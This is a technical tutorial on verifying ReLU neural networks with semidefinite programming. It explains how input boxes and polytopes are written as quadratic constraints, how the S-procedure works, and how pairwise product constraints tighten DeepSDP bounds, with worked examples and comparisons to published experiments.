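# Encoding Input Sets and Output Reachable Sets as Quadratic Constraints in Neural Network Verification

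## The verification problem and its matrix inequality

Neural network verification is the task of proving that a trained network behaves acceptably on every input in a given set. For an image classifier, a typical question is whether the label of a correctly classified photograph stays the same when every pixel may change by at most ε. In control engineering, the network may compute a vehicle's steering command, and the question is whether the command stays within limits for every state the vehicle could be in. Both questions cover infinitely many inputs, so testing inputs one by one cannot prove that the network behaves acceptably on all of them.

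A feed-forward network computes its output in layers. Starting from the input x⁰ = x, each layer multiplies the current vector by a weight matrix W, adds a bias vector b, and applies a fixed scalar function φ, the activation function, to every coordinate:

xᵏ⁺¹ = φ(Wᵏxᵏ + bᵏ) for k = 0, …, L−1, and f(x) = Wᴸxᴸ + bᴸ.

The last step has no activation function. The coordinates of x¹, …, xᴸ are the outputs of the neurons in the L hidden layers. The activation function is always the rectified linear unit (ReLU), φ(x) = max(0, x).

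The input set X contains all inputs that the guarantee must cover, and the reachable set f(X) contains all outputs that the network produces from them. The network is safe on X exactly when f(X) ⊆ S_y, where S_y is the set of acceptable outputs. For the classifier, X is a box around the photograph, and S_y contains the score vectors in which the correct class scores at least as high as every other class.

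Computing f(X) exactly is hard. Each ReLU can fold its input space along a flat boundary, so even a convex X can have a nonconvex image with many pieces. Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026) note in *(DNN)^2* that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard, so no known algorithm avoids exponential running time in the worst case. Existing exact methods search over which neurons are on and which are off, and they work well on small networks.

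The usual approach is to use an outer approximation, a simpler set Ỹ that is guaranteed to contain f(X). If Ỹ lies inside S_y, then so does f(X), which proves the property. If part of Ỹ lies outside S_y, the test is inconclusive, because that part may contain real outputs of the network or only points that the approximation added. In the tutorial *An Introduction to Neural Network Analysis via Semidefinite Programming*, Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas call methods of this kind incomplete, because they can fail to confirm a property that holds.

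How often the method fails to confirm a true requirement depends on how loose the approximation is. *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints* (Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, 2019) bounds the largest output of each of 100 random networks with ten inputs and two hidden layers. The true maximum averaged 2.04, and the bound averaged 2.52. If a network had exactly those two values, its output would stay below 2.3, but the method could not confirm it. The exact search took about 26 seconds per network, compared with 8 for the bound, and the paper gives no exact-search results for three hidden layers.

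The DeepSDP method draws on robust control, the branch of control theory concerned with guarantees for systems with imperfectly known parts. Engineers replace a component that is hard to analyze with quadratic inequalities that its inputs and outputs always satisfy, then reason from those inequalities alone. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, had already used semidefinite programming (defined below) to bound ReLU networks. DeepSDP brought in the formulation from robust control, with separate quadratic descriptions of the inputs, the activation functions and the outputs.

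### Sets and neurons as quadratic inequalities

Take the interval 1 ≤ x ≤ 3. A number x lies in it exactly when (x − 1)(3 − x) ≥ 0, since the two factors have opposite signs everywhere outside. Multiplied out, the condition is −x² + 4x − 3 ≥ 0, and in matrix form it is

[x;1]ᵀP[x;1] ≥ 0 with P = [−1 2; 2 −3],

where a semicolon starts a new row. The coefficient of x² goes in the top left corner and the constant in the bottom right. The linear coefficient, 4, splits into two equal halves off the diagonal, which keeps P symmetric. Appending a 1 to x is what allows one matrix to hold the quadratic, linear and constant terms together.

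The same form works when x is a vector. A quadratic constraint for a set X is an inequality [x;1]ᵀP[x;1] ≥ 0 that holds for every x in X. It may also hold for other points, so a family of quadratic constraints generally describes a set larger than X. If P₁ and P₂ both give valid constraints, so does any sum of them with nonnegative weights, so a solver can search over a family of matrices P instead of using a fixed one. Boxes, polytopes, zonotopes and ellipsoids each have their own family.

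The example used throughout is a single neuron, y = max(0, x), with x in [−1, 1], which is small enough to check by hand. Its true output set is [0, 1]. The input set gives the constraint (x + 1)(1 − x) = 1 − x² ≥ 0, so P = γ[−1 0; 0 1] for any weight γ ≥ 0.

The neuron itself also needs a quadratic description. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming*, use the fact that y = max(0, x) holds if and only if

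y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, and y² = xy.

The equation y(y − x) = 0 means that y is either 0 or x, which alone allows every point on two crossing lines. The two inequalities force y to be at least the larger of 0 and x, so only the half of each line where y = max(0, x) remains. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (Khalife, Farhood and Garoche, 2026) replaces the equation with the inequality y(x − y) ≥ 0. This is equivalent because the other two inequalities already make y(x − y) zero or negative.

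This description is complete for a single neuron but not for a layer, because it treats each neuron separately. Any two ReLUs with inputs xᵢ, xⱼ and outputs yᵢ, yⱼ also satisfy (yᵢ − yⱼ)² ≤ (yᵢ − yⱼ)(xᵢ − xⱼ), because the slope of the function between any two points is between 0 and 1. In the DeepSDP experiments, adding these pairwise constraints made little difference within one layer but a large difference across layers, though their number grows with the square of the number of neurons. *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* (2024) characterises all quadratic constraints that a group of ReLUs satisfies. According to Khalife and colleagues, imposing the full characterisation on all hidden neurons at once takes too much computation, so they apply a relaxed version to small blocks.

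Knowing the range of a neuron's input also tightens the constraints. If the input x is never negative on X, the inequality y ≥ x becomes the equation y = x. If x is always negative on X, y ≥ 0 becomes y = 0. DeepSDP gets these ranges from a preliminary pass that propagates intervals through the network layer by layer and takes little computation.

### Multipliers and the S-procedure

At this point there is a list of quadratic inequalities known to be true, and one more, the safety claim, that someone would like to derive from them. Write the known ones as g₁(x) ≥ 0, …, gₘ(x) ≥ 0 and the wanted one as g₀(x) ≥ 0. The S-procedure looks for nonnegative numbers τ₁, …, τₘ such that

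g₀(x) ≥ τ₁g₁(x) + … + τₘgₘ(x) for every x whatsoever.

If such numbers exist, the claim follows, because wherever all the gᵢ are nonnegative, the right-hand side is nonnegative and g₀ is at least as large. The numbers τᵢ are called multipliers. When a known fact is an equation, its multiplier may have either sign, because its term is zero wherever the equation holds.

The condition above is useful because deciding directly whether one quadratic inequality follows from several others can take exponential time. With each gᵢ in matrix form, gᵢ(x) = [x;1]ᵀPᵢ[x;1], the condition means that the matrix M = P₀ − τ₁P₁ − … − τₘPₘ is positive semidefinite, so vᵀMv ≥ 0 for every vector v. (A matrix N is negative semidefinite, written N ⪯ 0, if vᵀNv ≤ 0 for every v.) M is affine in the unknown multipliers τᵢ. Requiring a symmetric matrix that is affine in the unknowns to be semidefinite is a linear matrix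 inequality, or LMI. Minimising a linear function of the unknowns under such requirements is a semidefinite program, or SDP. SDPs are convex, and standard solvers handle them efficiently at moderate sizes.

The condition is always sufficient, but whether it is also necessary depends on the number of known inequalities. With a single known inequality g₁ ≥ 0, the S-procedure condition is necessary if some point makes g₁ strictly positive. Yakubovich proved this in 1971, and *A Survey of the S-Lemma* (Pólik and Terlaky, 2007) gives three proofs. Without such a point, the condition may not be necessary. For example, −x² ≥ 0 holds only at x = 0, so it implies x ≥ 0, but no τ makes x + τx² nonnegative for all x.

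With several known inequalities the method can miss true consequences, and lecture notes from Stanford's *Linear matrix inequalities and the S-procedure* (2009) accordingly label the two cases "lossless" and "lossy". Pólik and Terlaky repeat a simple example. From u² ≥ 1, v² ≥ 1, u ≥ 0 and v ≥ 0 it plainly follows that uv ≥ 1. An S-procedure proof would need multipliers a, b, c, d ≥ 0 with

uv − 1 − a(u² − 1) − b(v² − 1) − cu − dv ≥ 0 for all u and v.

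Setting v = 0 and letting u grow forces a = 0, and the same argument with u and v swapped forces b = 0. The remaining expression is uv plus linear and constant terms, which goes to minus infinity along u = −v. So no multipliers exist, although the claim is true. A network with hundreds of neurons gives us hundreds of known facts, so verification clearly falls in the lossy case.

### The three blocks

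To add the inequalities for the inputs, the neurons and the outputs, one has to write them all in the same variables. DeepSDP uses the stacked vector

v = [x; x¹; …; xᴸ; 1],

which holds the input, all hidden activations and a final 1. Anything that a constraint mentions is a linear function of v. The input to the first layer's activation function, for instance, is W⁰x + b⁰, which is W⁰ times the first part of v plus b⁰ times its last entry. So if a constraint has the form uᵀRu, and a matrix E computes u from v, then uᵀRu = vᵀ(EᵀRE)v, and EᵀRE is the same constraint in the common variables. The safety test is then the single matrix inequality

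M_in(P) + M_mid(Q) + M_out(S) ⪯ 0.

M_in(P) encodes the input set. The matrix E in M_in(P) extracts [x;1] from v, so vᵀM_in(P)v = [x;1]ᵀP[x;1]. P contains the multipliers for the input constraints.

M_mid(Q) encodes the hidden layers. The matrix Q is a sum of the ReLU facts for all neurons, each weighted by its multiplier. The matrices on either side of Q contain the weights and biases of the hidden layers and link each neuron's output to its input. When v comes from a run of the network, vᵀM_mid(Q)v ≥ 0.

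M_out(S) encodes the claim about the output, [x; f(x); 1]ᵀS[x; f(x); 1] ≤ 0. It contains the last layer's weights because f(x) = Wᴸxᴸ + bᴸ. Each half-space or ellipsoid in output space gives a particular S. The claim requires its quadratic to be at most zero, while the quadratics for the known facts are at least zero. Moving M_out(S) to the other side of the matrix inequality therefore recovers the S-procedure, with −M_out(S) as the quadratic to be shown nonnegative.

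The proof that the test is sound takes a few lines. Suppose a solver has found P and Q that satisfy the matrix inequality. Pick any x in X, run the network on it, and collect the results in v. Multiplying the inequality by vᵀ on the left and by v on the right gives

vᵀM_in(P)v + vᵀM_mid(Q)v + vᵀM_out(S)v ≤ 0.

The first term is nonnegative because x is in X. The second is nonnegative because the hidden activations in v are ReLU outputs. The third term must therefore be zero or negative, which proves the claim for this x. Since x was arbitrary, the claim holds on all of X. If the safe set needs several inequalities, as in the classifier example, each gets its own matrix inequality with its own P and Q.

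For the single neuron, v = [x; y; 1]. Let the claim be y ≤ d, written as 2(y − d) ≤ 0 to avoid fractions. With multipliers γ, ν, η ≥ 0 and λ of either sign, the test asks whether

γ(1 − x²) + λ(xy − y²) + ν(y − x) + ηy + 2(y − d) ≤ 0 for all x and y.

Take d = 1. The choice γ = 1, λ = 2, ν = η = 0 makes the left-hand side equal to −(x − y)² − (y − 1)², which is never positive. As a sum of the three blocks, the same calculation reads

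[−1 0 0; 0 0 0; 0 0 1] + [0 1 0; 1 −2 0; 0 0 0] + [0 0 0; 0 0 1; 0 1 −2] = [−1 1 0; 1 −2 1; 0 1 −1],

and the last matrix is negative semidefinite. So y ≤ 1 for every x in [−1, 1], which is the best possible upper bound. Four facts went in, so Yakubovich's theorem gave no assurance that this would work out.

Two variations on the example show that the test can fail because the claim is false or because the constraints omit a fact needed to prove it. With d = 0.9, the left-hand side at x = y = 1 equals η + 0.2, which is positive for every permitted η. No multipliers exist, and the claim is false because the neuron does output 1. With d = 1 the claim is true, but suppose we leave out the fact y² = xy by setting λ = 0. The left-hand side then has no y² term, and the coefficient of y is ν + η + 2 > 0, so the expression grows without limit as y does. The test therefore fails for d = 1, and it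 would fail even for d = 1,000. In both variations, the solver reports that the matrix inequality has no solution.

The soundness proof used only the fact that P's inequality holds on X. Any family of valid inequalities therefore gives correct proofs. Enlarging the family can tighten the bound and never invalidates it, but it adds multipliers for the solver to find.

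## Hyperrectangles and the two meanings of an exact description

A hyperrectangle, or box, is the set of points x with lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ for i = 1, …, n. In the image-classifier example, the box around a photograph x* has lᵢ = xᵢ* − ε and uᵢ = xᵢ* + ε.

The quadratic description of a box repeats the interval construction once per coordinate, which gives (xᵢ − lᵢ)(uᵢ − xᵢ) = −xᵢ² + (lᵢ + uᵢ)xᵢ − lᵢuᵢ ≥ 0. Weighting each product by a multiplier γᵢ ≥ 0 and adding them up gives

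Σγᵢ(xᵢ − lᵢ)(uᵢ − xᵢ) = [x;1]ᵀP[x;1] ≥ 0 with P = [−Γ ½Γ(l+u); ½(l+u)ᵀΓ −lᵀΓu],

where Γ is the diagonal matrix with γ₁, …, γₙ on its diagonal. For the single interval 1 ≤ x ≤ 3 and γ = 1, this is the matrix [−1 2; 2 −3] from before. Fazlyab and colleagues use twice this matrix, which changes nothing, since the solver is free to halve the multipliers. P is linear in the γᵢ, so it fits directly into the input block M_in(P) of the matrix inequality.

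### A box as a family of ellipsoids

Write mᵢ = (lᵢ + uᵢ)/2 for the midpoint of side i and rᵢ = (uᵢ − lᵢ)/2 for half its length. Then (xᵢ − lᵢ)(uᵢ − xᵢ) = rᵢ² − (xᵢ − mᵢ)², and the summed constraint becomes

Σγᵢ(xᵢ − mᵢ)² ≤ Σγᵢrᵢ².

If all γᵢ are positive, this is an ellipsoid with its axes along the coordinate directions. At a corner of the box, every |xᵢ − mᵢ| equals rᵢ, so the two sides are equal and the corner lies on the ellipsoid's surface. Positive multipliers therefore always give an ellipsoid that encloses the box and passes through all 2ⁿ corners, and their ratios determine which one. In two dimensions, the ellipse stretches along the x₂ axis as γ₂ shrinks relative to γ₁, and it becomes the strip l₁ ≤ x₁ ≤ u₁ at γ₂ = 0.

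The multipliers are unknowns of the semidefinite program, so in effect the solver picks the best of these ellipsoids for each question. If the question is linear, the best one loses nothing. Take the box [−1, 1]ⁿ and ask for the maximum of cᵀx. The true answer is Σ|cᵢ|, reached at the corner where each xᵢ has the sign of cᵢ. On the ellipsoid Σγᵢxᵢ² ≤ Σγᵢ, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

cᵀx = Σ(cᵢ/√γᵢ)(√γᵢxᵢ) ≤ √(Σγᵢ · Σcᵢ²/γᵢ),

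and some point of the ellipsoid attains this value. A second use of Cauchy-Schwarz shows that the right-hand side is never below Σ|cᵢ|, with equality when γᵢ is proportional to |cᵢ|. (Where cᵢ = 0, set γᵢ = 0 and drop the term.) So the minimum over all the ellipsoids is Σ|cᵢ|, the true maximum over the box.

For c = (3, 1), the true maximum is 4. Equal multipliers give a disc of radius √2 and a bound of √20 ≈ 4.47, while γ = (3, 1) gives exactly 4. For c = (1, 1), equal multipliers give the true maximum of 2, while γ = (3, 1) gives 2.31. No single ellipsoid gives the exact maximum for both, so it matters that the solver can choose new multipliers for each c.

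In S-procedure form the whole argument is one identity:

Σ|cᵢ| − cᵀx = ½Σ|cᵢ|(1 − xᵢ²) + ½Σ|cᵢ|(xᵢ − sᵢ)², where sᵢ is the sign of cᵢ.

The first sum on the right uses the box constraints with multipliers ½|cᵢ|, and the second is a sum of squares. Here the S-procedure is lossless for any n, even though it combines several inequalities.

For a box with unequal sides, the right multipliers are proportional to |cᵢ|/rᵢ, which grows without bound as a side length approaches zero. A fixed pixel gives the constraint −(xᵢ − lᵢ)² ≥ 0. As with −x² ≥ 0 in the earlier example, the solver can approach the correct bound but never reach it with finite multipliers. It is better to substitute the pixel's constant value into the network beforehand.

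If the preliminary interval pass shows that every ReLU stays on or stays off throughout X, then f is affine on X, and by the result for linear questions the program returns the exact maximum of any linear function of the output. If some neurons can switch, the program's answer is no longer guaranteed to be exact. For fixed hidden activations, the ReLU terms of the matrix inequality are linear in x, and the best γᵢ is proportional to the absolute value of the coefficient of xᵢ. But these coefficients change with the hidden activations, and the same Γ has to work for all activations.

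### Exact description and complete family

Even when the box constraints capture the box exactly in one sense, they may still contribute to the looseness, because "exact" can refer to two different properties.

A family of quadratic inequalities is an exact description of X if its common solutions are exactly the points of X. Fazlyab and colleagues prove that the diagonal family above has this property. Setting every multiplier except γᵢ to zero leaves lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ, and imposing these bounds for every i leaves only the box.

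A family is complete for X if every quadratic function that is nonnegative on X equals a member of the family plus a quadratic that is nonnegative everywhere. The S-procedure can prove every true quadratic statement about X exactly when the family is complete. The diagonal family is not complete for n ≥ 2.

Take the square [0, 1]² and the function x₁x₂, whose minimum there is obviously 0. The best lower bound from the diagonal family is −1/8. The proof that −1/8 is a valid bound is the identity

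x₁x₂ + 1/8 − ½[x₁(1 − x₁) + x₂(1 − x₂)] = ½(x₁ + x₂ − ½)².

Two points outside the square, approximately (0.683, −0.183) and (−0.183, 0.683), show that no other multipliers do better (the exact coordinates are (1 ± √3)/4). Each point violates one of the box constraints, but x₁(1 − x₁) and x₂(1 − x₂) both average to zero over the pair. An S-procedure proof is an inequality that holds at every point of the plane, so it also holds on average over these two points. Since the known inequalities hold on average, any lower bound they prove must hold for the average of x₁x₂. At both points x₁x₂ = −1/8, so no proof from the diagonal family can establish a higher lower bound.

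This averaging argument shows why the two properties differ. An exact description excludes each individual point outside the box, but a complete family must also exclude groups of outside points that satisfy the constraints only on average.

Adding the inequality x₁x₂ ≥ 0, which holds on the square because both factors are nonnegative, restores the bound to 0 with multiplier 1. The same approach works for any box. A box has 2n linear bounds, xᵢ − lᵢ ≥ 0 and uᵢ − xᵢ ≥ 0, and the product of any two different bounds is a valid quadratic inequality. This gives 2n² − n products, n of which form the diagonal family. Squares of single bounds are left out because they are nonnegative everywhere. Multiplying linear inequalities in pairs and treating each product xᵢxⱼ as a new variable is known in optimisation as the reformulation-linearisation technique (RLT).

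### Why the products are not enough in general

All pairwise products together form a complete family for n = 2 but not for any larger n. Qiu and Yıldırım (2023), in *On Exact and Inexact RLT and SDP-RLT Relaxations of Quadratic Programs*, credit this result to Anstreicher and Burer. A three-dimensional case is small enough to check by hand. On [0, 1]³ let

q = 1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃.

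This function is linear in each variable separately, so it reaches its minimum at a corner. Its corner values are 0 and 1, so the minimum is 0. The diagonal family gives the lower bound −1/8, through the identity q + 1/8 = ½Σxᵢ(1 − xᵢ) + ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 3/2)². This time the other twelve products do not improve the bound, because q equals −1/8 at the point (1.207, 0.146, 0.146) and at its two cyclic shifts, and all fifteen product constraints hold when averaged over these three points.

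Yıldırım (2025), in *Relaxations of KKT Conditions do not Strengthen Finite RLT and SDP-RLT Bounds*, proves that adding the minimiser's first-order optimality conditions recovers none of the loss when the original bound is finite.

No manageable list of extra inequalities is likely to make the family of quadratic constraints for the box complete. A symmetric matrix Q is copositive if xᵀQx ≥ 0 for every x with nonnegative entries. Dividing a nonzero x of this kind by its largest entry puts it in [0, 1]ⁿ without changing the sign of xᵀQx, so Q is copositive exactly when xᵀQx is nonnegative on the unit box. If a complete family for the box had a compact description by linear matrix inequalities, we could therefore test copositivity by solving one semidefinite program of moderate size. But testing copositivity is co-NP-complete, as Zhang and colleagues note, so nobody expects an efficient test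 to exist. Minimising a general quadratic over a box is NP-hard for closely related reasons.

### The completely positive view

The same difficulty appears more cleanly when one writes the whole verification problem in terms of products. *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* (Brown, Schmerling and colleagues, 2022) first splits each neuron into two nonnegative parts. If z is the neuron's input and y = max(0, z) is its output, the parts are y and y − z, and the ReLU condition is that their product is zero. Each input inequality gets a slack variable that measures the distance to the bound, such as s = u − x for the bound x ≤ u. The network then consists of linear equations in nonnegative variables, plus one zero product per neuron.

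These variables and a final 1 form a vector w, and the matrix wwᵀ contains every pairwise product of its entries. If two variables must have a product of zero, the corresponding matrix entry must be zero. Each linear equation becomes two conditions on the matrix, one from the equation itself and one from its square. The set of matrices of the form wwᵀ is not convex, so Brown and colleagues allow sums of them, Σₖwₖwₖᵀ, with every wₖ entrywise nonnegative. A matrix with such a factorisation is called completely positive.

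They prove that this enlargement does not change the optimal value. The pairs of conditions ensure that each wₖ satisfies the linear equations on its own. Because the entries are nonnegative, a sum of products can be zero only if each product is zero, so each wₖ also satisfies the ReLU condition. Every term then represents an actual run of the network, up to scaling, and minimising a linear function over averages of runs gives the same value as minimising it over the runs themselves. This gives an exact convex formulation of ReLU verification with only linear constraints and one cone constraint. The computational difficulty comes entirely from the cone constraint, since even testing whether a matrix is completely positive is NP-hard.

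A solver can handle the slightly larger cone of doubly nonnegative matrices, which are positive semidefinite and have no negative entries. The two cones coincide up to size 4 × 4, but a larger doubly nonnegative matrix may have no factorisation into nonnegative vectors. Every way of splitting it into vectors then includes some that violate constraints individually, even though the total satisfies them, as with the two points outside the square.

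For a box, this relaxation already contains all the pairwise products of the bounds. With a slack variable for each of the 2n bounds, these products are entries of the matrix, and the relaxation requires every entry to be nonnegative. Brown and colleagues prove more generally that multiplying the linear inequalities in pairs adds nothing to the relaxation. The matrix also contains products of an input bound with a neuron and of one neuron with another, which do not appear in a description of the input set alone.

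To measure how much each group of constraints matters, Brown and colleagues removed one group at a time on 100 random networks with two inputs and one hidden layer of ten neurons. The full doubly nonnegative relaxation was often exact. Without the requirement of nonnegative entries, relative errors ranged from 243 to about 51,000, which makes the bounds useless. Dropping that requirement removes the sign conditions on inputs, slacks and neurons all at once, so we can't tell from these errors how much the input products contribute. A comparison with DeepSDP is more informative, because they write DeepSDP with the encoding for general polytopes, which includes the products of different input bounds. Its median gap was still orders of magnitude larger than that of the doubly nonnegative relaxation, so most of the difference must come from constraints that involve the neurons.

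Zhang and colleagues have since reduced the computation needed to solve the doubly nonnegative relaxation by searching over low-rank matrices. On 100 test networks, their bounds matched the exact value in 95% of cases.

### Do extra input products tighten a network bound?

Fazlyab and colleagues considered adding the remaining products to DeepSDP but did not. They report that in their computations the extra constraints "would not tighten the relaxation", but they give no figures for this comparison. Their synthetic experiments use random networks and linear bounds on the output.

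As a general rule the statement is false, and one neuron is enough to show it. Let y = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) on the square [0, 1]², and look for the smallest d such that y − x₁ ≤ d. Since x₂ ≤ 1, y is never larger than x₁, so the true answer is d = 0. Now take the following two points, where z = x₁ + x₂ − 1 is the neuron's input:

| x₁ | x₂ | z | y | x₁(1 − x₁) | x₂(1 − x₂) | y − x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
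| 0.5 | 1.207 | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.207 |
| −0.207 | 0.5 | −0.707 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.207 |

Both points obey the ReLU exactly, and the two box constraints average to zero. With the diagonal family, then, no proof can reach a d below 0.207. Adding the single product x₁(1 − x₂) ≥ 0, which both points violate, gives a proof for d = 1/8:

1/8 − (y − x₁) = ½x₁(1 − x₁) + ½x₂(1 − x₂) + x₁(1 − x₂) + 2y(z − y) + 2(y − z/2 − ¼)².

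The term y(z − y) is zero for a ReLU, and everything else on the right is nonnegative on the square. Adding more inequalities in x₁ and x₂ alone does not help further, so the remaining 1/8 comes from how the program describes the neuron.

So input products can improve a network bound, but the evidence usually cited for how often they do so by a worthwhile amount comes from other problems. Anstreicher (2007), in *Semidefinite Programming versus the Reformulation-Linearization Technique for Nonconvex Quadratically Constrained Quadratic Programming*, tested fifteen problems that ask for the maximum of an indefinite quadratic over a box in 30 dimensions. Semidefiniteness with the diagonal constraints left an average gap of 5.58% to the true optimum. Adding all the products reduced the average gap to 0.41%, and the gap was zero to two decimal places in eight of the fifteen problems. The products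 without semidefiniteness left a gap of about 77%, so the improvement needs both. Adding the products also increased the solution time from about one second per problem to more than 200 seconds.

In those problems, the function being bounded contains terms xᵢxⱼ, as in the −1/8 example. In a ReLU verification problem with a linear claim, the neuron constraints multiply inputs by hidden activations and hidden activations by each other, but never one input by another, except for neurons known to be always on. A multiplier on x₁(1 − x₂) can therefore help only indirectly, by limiting how the inputs vary together, as it did for the single neuron. This may be why random networks showed no effect. Anstreicher's paper also includes a quadratic problem where the products don't help, which is to spread n points as far apart as possible in a square. Adding the products left the semidefinite bound unchanged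 in every instance up to n = 50.

A lack of improvement also means little if the bound was already exact or nearly so. *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* (2025) proves that under certain conditions DeepSDP is exact even without the constraints that couple pairs of neurons. In those cases, no extra inequality can lower the bound. In DeepSDP's tests with one hidden layer, the average bound was 1.12 against a true maximum of 1.07. The gap was larger with two layers, but Fazlyab and colleagues do not say which networks they tried the products on.

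Two papers on neural networks seem to contradict each other about RLT, but they multiply different variables, so their conclusions are compatible. Ma and Sojoudi (2020), in *A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks*, conclude that RLT constraints only add computing time. Their proof covers only the product of the inequality y − z ≥ 0 with itself for each neuron, not products of two different bounds. The product they consider is a square, and semidefiniteness already implies that squares are nonnegative.

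Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio (2022), in *Tight Neural Network Verification via Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Reformulations*, found large gains. They add constraints to a semidefinite program that handles the network layer by layer. The full list of added constraints involves products of two inputs, products of two neurons in the same hidden layer, and products of variables in neighbouring layers. The experiments use only the products between neighbouring layers, and only a fifth of those, chosen by the size of the connecting weights. This set includes inputs multiplied by first-layer neurons but no products of two inputs.

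They tested the method on the first 100 images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The share of images proven robust rose from 60% to 82% for a network with five hidden layers of 100 neurons, and from 22% to 56% for one with eight such layers. Solver time per image rose from 1,900 to 3,297 seconds on the smaller network and from 7,119 to 10,800 on the larger. These strong results are for products that involve hidden neurons, so they do not contradict what Fazlyab and colleagues observed about products of inputs.

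None of these published experiments tests the input products separately on trained networks, so how much they typically help there is unknown. An image with 28 × 28 pixels has 784 diagonal constraints and more than 1.2 million products, so including every product would make the problem much larger. A sensible compromise would be to start with the diagonal constraints, add a few products for inputs that feed strongly into the same undecided neurons, and keep those products only if they tighten the bound.

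Later work has mostly focused on parts of the problem other than the input set. Lan, Brückner and Lomuscio (2023), in *A Semidefinite Relaxation Based Branch-and-Bound Method for Tight Neural Network Verification*, still describe the input box one coordinate at a time. They show that constraints of this kind are convex, so the average input in any solution of the relaxed program lies inside the box. The ReLU equation y² = yz is not convex, and it can hold on average over several points even when none of them is a run of the network. They therefore use their extra constraints and case splits to tighten the relaxation of that equation.

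## Polytopes and zonotopes as input sets

A box limits each input separately, but many input sets also limit inputs in combination. For example, each pixel of an image may change by at most ε while the total brightness stays nearly constant, or a vehicle can steer sharply only at low speed. A polytope X = {x : Hx ≤ h} can express such limits. Each of the m rows Hᵢ of H gives one inequality, Hᵢx ≤ hᵢ. A box is a special case with 2n rows.

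The slack sᵢ(x) = hᵢ − Hᵢx measures how far x is from violating inequality i. On X all slacks are nonnegative, so the product of any two is nonnegative as well:

sᵢsⱼ = (Hᵢx − hᵢ)(Hⱼx − hⱼ) ≥ 0 for i ≠ j.

Fazlyab and colleagues give each product a multiplier Γᵢⱼ = Γⱼᵢ ≥ 0 and add everything up:

(Hx − h)ᵀΓ(Hx − h) = [x;1]ᵀP[x;1] ≥ 0 with P = [HᵀΓH −HᵀΓh; −hᵀΓH hᵀΓh].

Γ is symmetric, with nonnegative entries and a zero diagonal. P is linear in Γ, so it fits into the input block M_in(P) as before.

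*Reach-SDP* (Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020), which analyses networks that control a linear system, uses the same matrix without requiring a zero diagonal. This extra freedom doesn't help, because a positive Γᵢᵢ adds a multiple of sᵢ², and so a positive semidefinite matrix, to a sum that must be negative semidefinite. Setting the diagonal to zero therefore keeps any solution valid and leaves the solver with m fewer unknowns.

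### When the products describe the polytope exactly

Multiplying slacks in pairs can lose information about their signs, because two negative slacks also have a positive product. For example, the quadrant x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ ≤ 0 has only one pair of inequalities, and their product gives x₁x₂ ≥ 0. This constraint also holds in the opposite quadrant, including at (5, 5), so no choice of multiplier can prove even x₁ ≤ 0.

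Fazlyab and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring the set {x : Hx > h} to be empty, meaning that no point violates all m inequalities at once. They argue that a point outside X violates some inequality i. If it satisfies another inequality j, then sᵢ and sⱼ have opposite signs and their product is negative, so the only points outside X that could go undetected are those that violate every inequality.

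The argument overlooks slacks that are exactly zero, which make the product zero rather than negative. The inequalities x₁ ≤ 0, −x₁ ≤ 0 and x₂ ≤ 0 describe a half-line. No point violates the first two together, so the condition holds, but the three products only force x₁ = 0 and admit the whole line. This can happen only when X has no interior. Suppose X has an interior point p, and some point q outside X satisfies every product inequality. Then q has no positive slack. Every slack falls from a positive value at p to zero or below at q, so just beyond q on the same line every slack is negative and {x : Hx > h} is not empty. The condition is therefore necessary and sufficient for sets with interior.

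The description is exact for every nonempty bounded polytope, even a flat one. The proof uses a vector λ with strictly positive entries and Hᵀλ = 0. By Stiemke's lemma, such a λ exists unless some direction d satisfies Hd ≤ 0 with at least one strict inequality. Moving from a point of X in such a direction would never reduce a slack, so X would extend forever, which contradicts boundedness.

The same λ also follows from a result that Qiu and Yıldırım (2023) derive from linear programming duality in *Polyhedral Properties of RLT Relaxations of Nonconvex Quadratic Programs*. A nonempty polyhedron is bounded exactly when every vector is a nonnegative combination of its face normals. For a bounded polyhedron, minus the sum of the normals is therefore such a combination, with coefficients uᵢ ≥ 0, and setting λᵢ = 1 + uᵢ gives Hᵀλ = 0.

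With this λ, the weighted sum of the slacks is the same at every point of space:

Σλᵢsᵢ(x) = λᵀh − (Hᵀλ)ᵀx = λᵀh.

For a polygon with normals of length 1, the side lengths can serve as weights. Each side length times the distance from x to that side is twice the area of the triangle with that side as its base and x as its apex. These triangles fill the polygon, so the constant is twice the polygon's area.

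The constant, κ, is nonnegative because every slack is nonnegative at a point of X. If a point outside X satisfied all the product constraints, one of its slacks would be negative, and the constraints would force all the others to be zero or negative. The weighted sum at that point would then be negative, but it must equal κ, so no such point exists.

The assumption that the set is nonempty is necessary. The inequalities x ≤ −1 and x ≥ 1 have no common solution, but their product, 1 − x² ≥ 0, holds on all of [−1, 1].

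### The linear inequalities add nothing

It may seem wasteful to throw away the original inequalities sᵢ ≥ 0 and keep only their products. For a bounded polytope with interior, it costs nothing. Multiplying κ = Σλⱼsⱼ by sᵢ gives

κsᵢ = λᵢsᵢ² + Σ λⱼsᵢsⱼ, where the sum runs over all j ≠ i.

The right-hand side is a square plus nonnegative multiples of the products. At an interior point all slacks are positive, so κ > 0 and we can divide by it. Wherever an S-procedure proof uses sᵢ ≥ 0 with some multiplier, this expression can take its place, and the bound stays the same. (In fact κ is positive for every bounded polytope with more than one point.)

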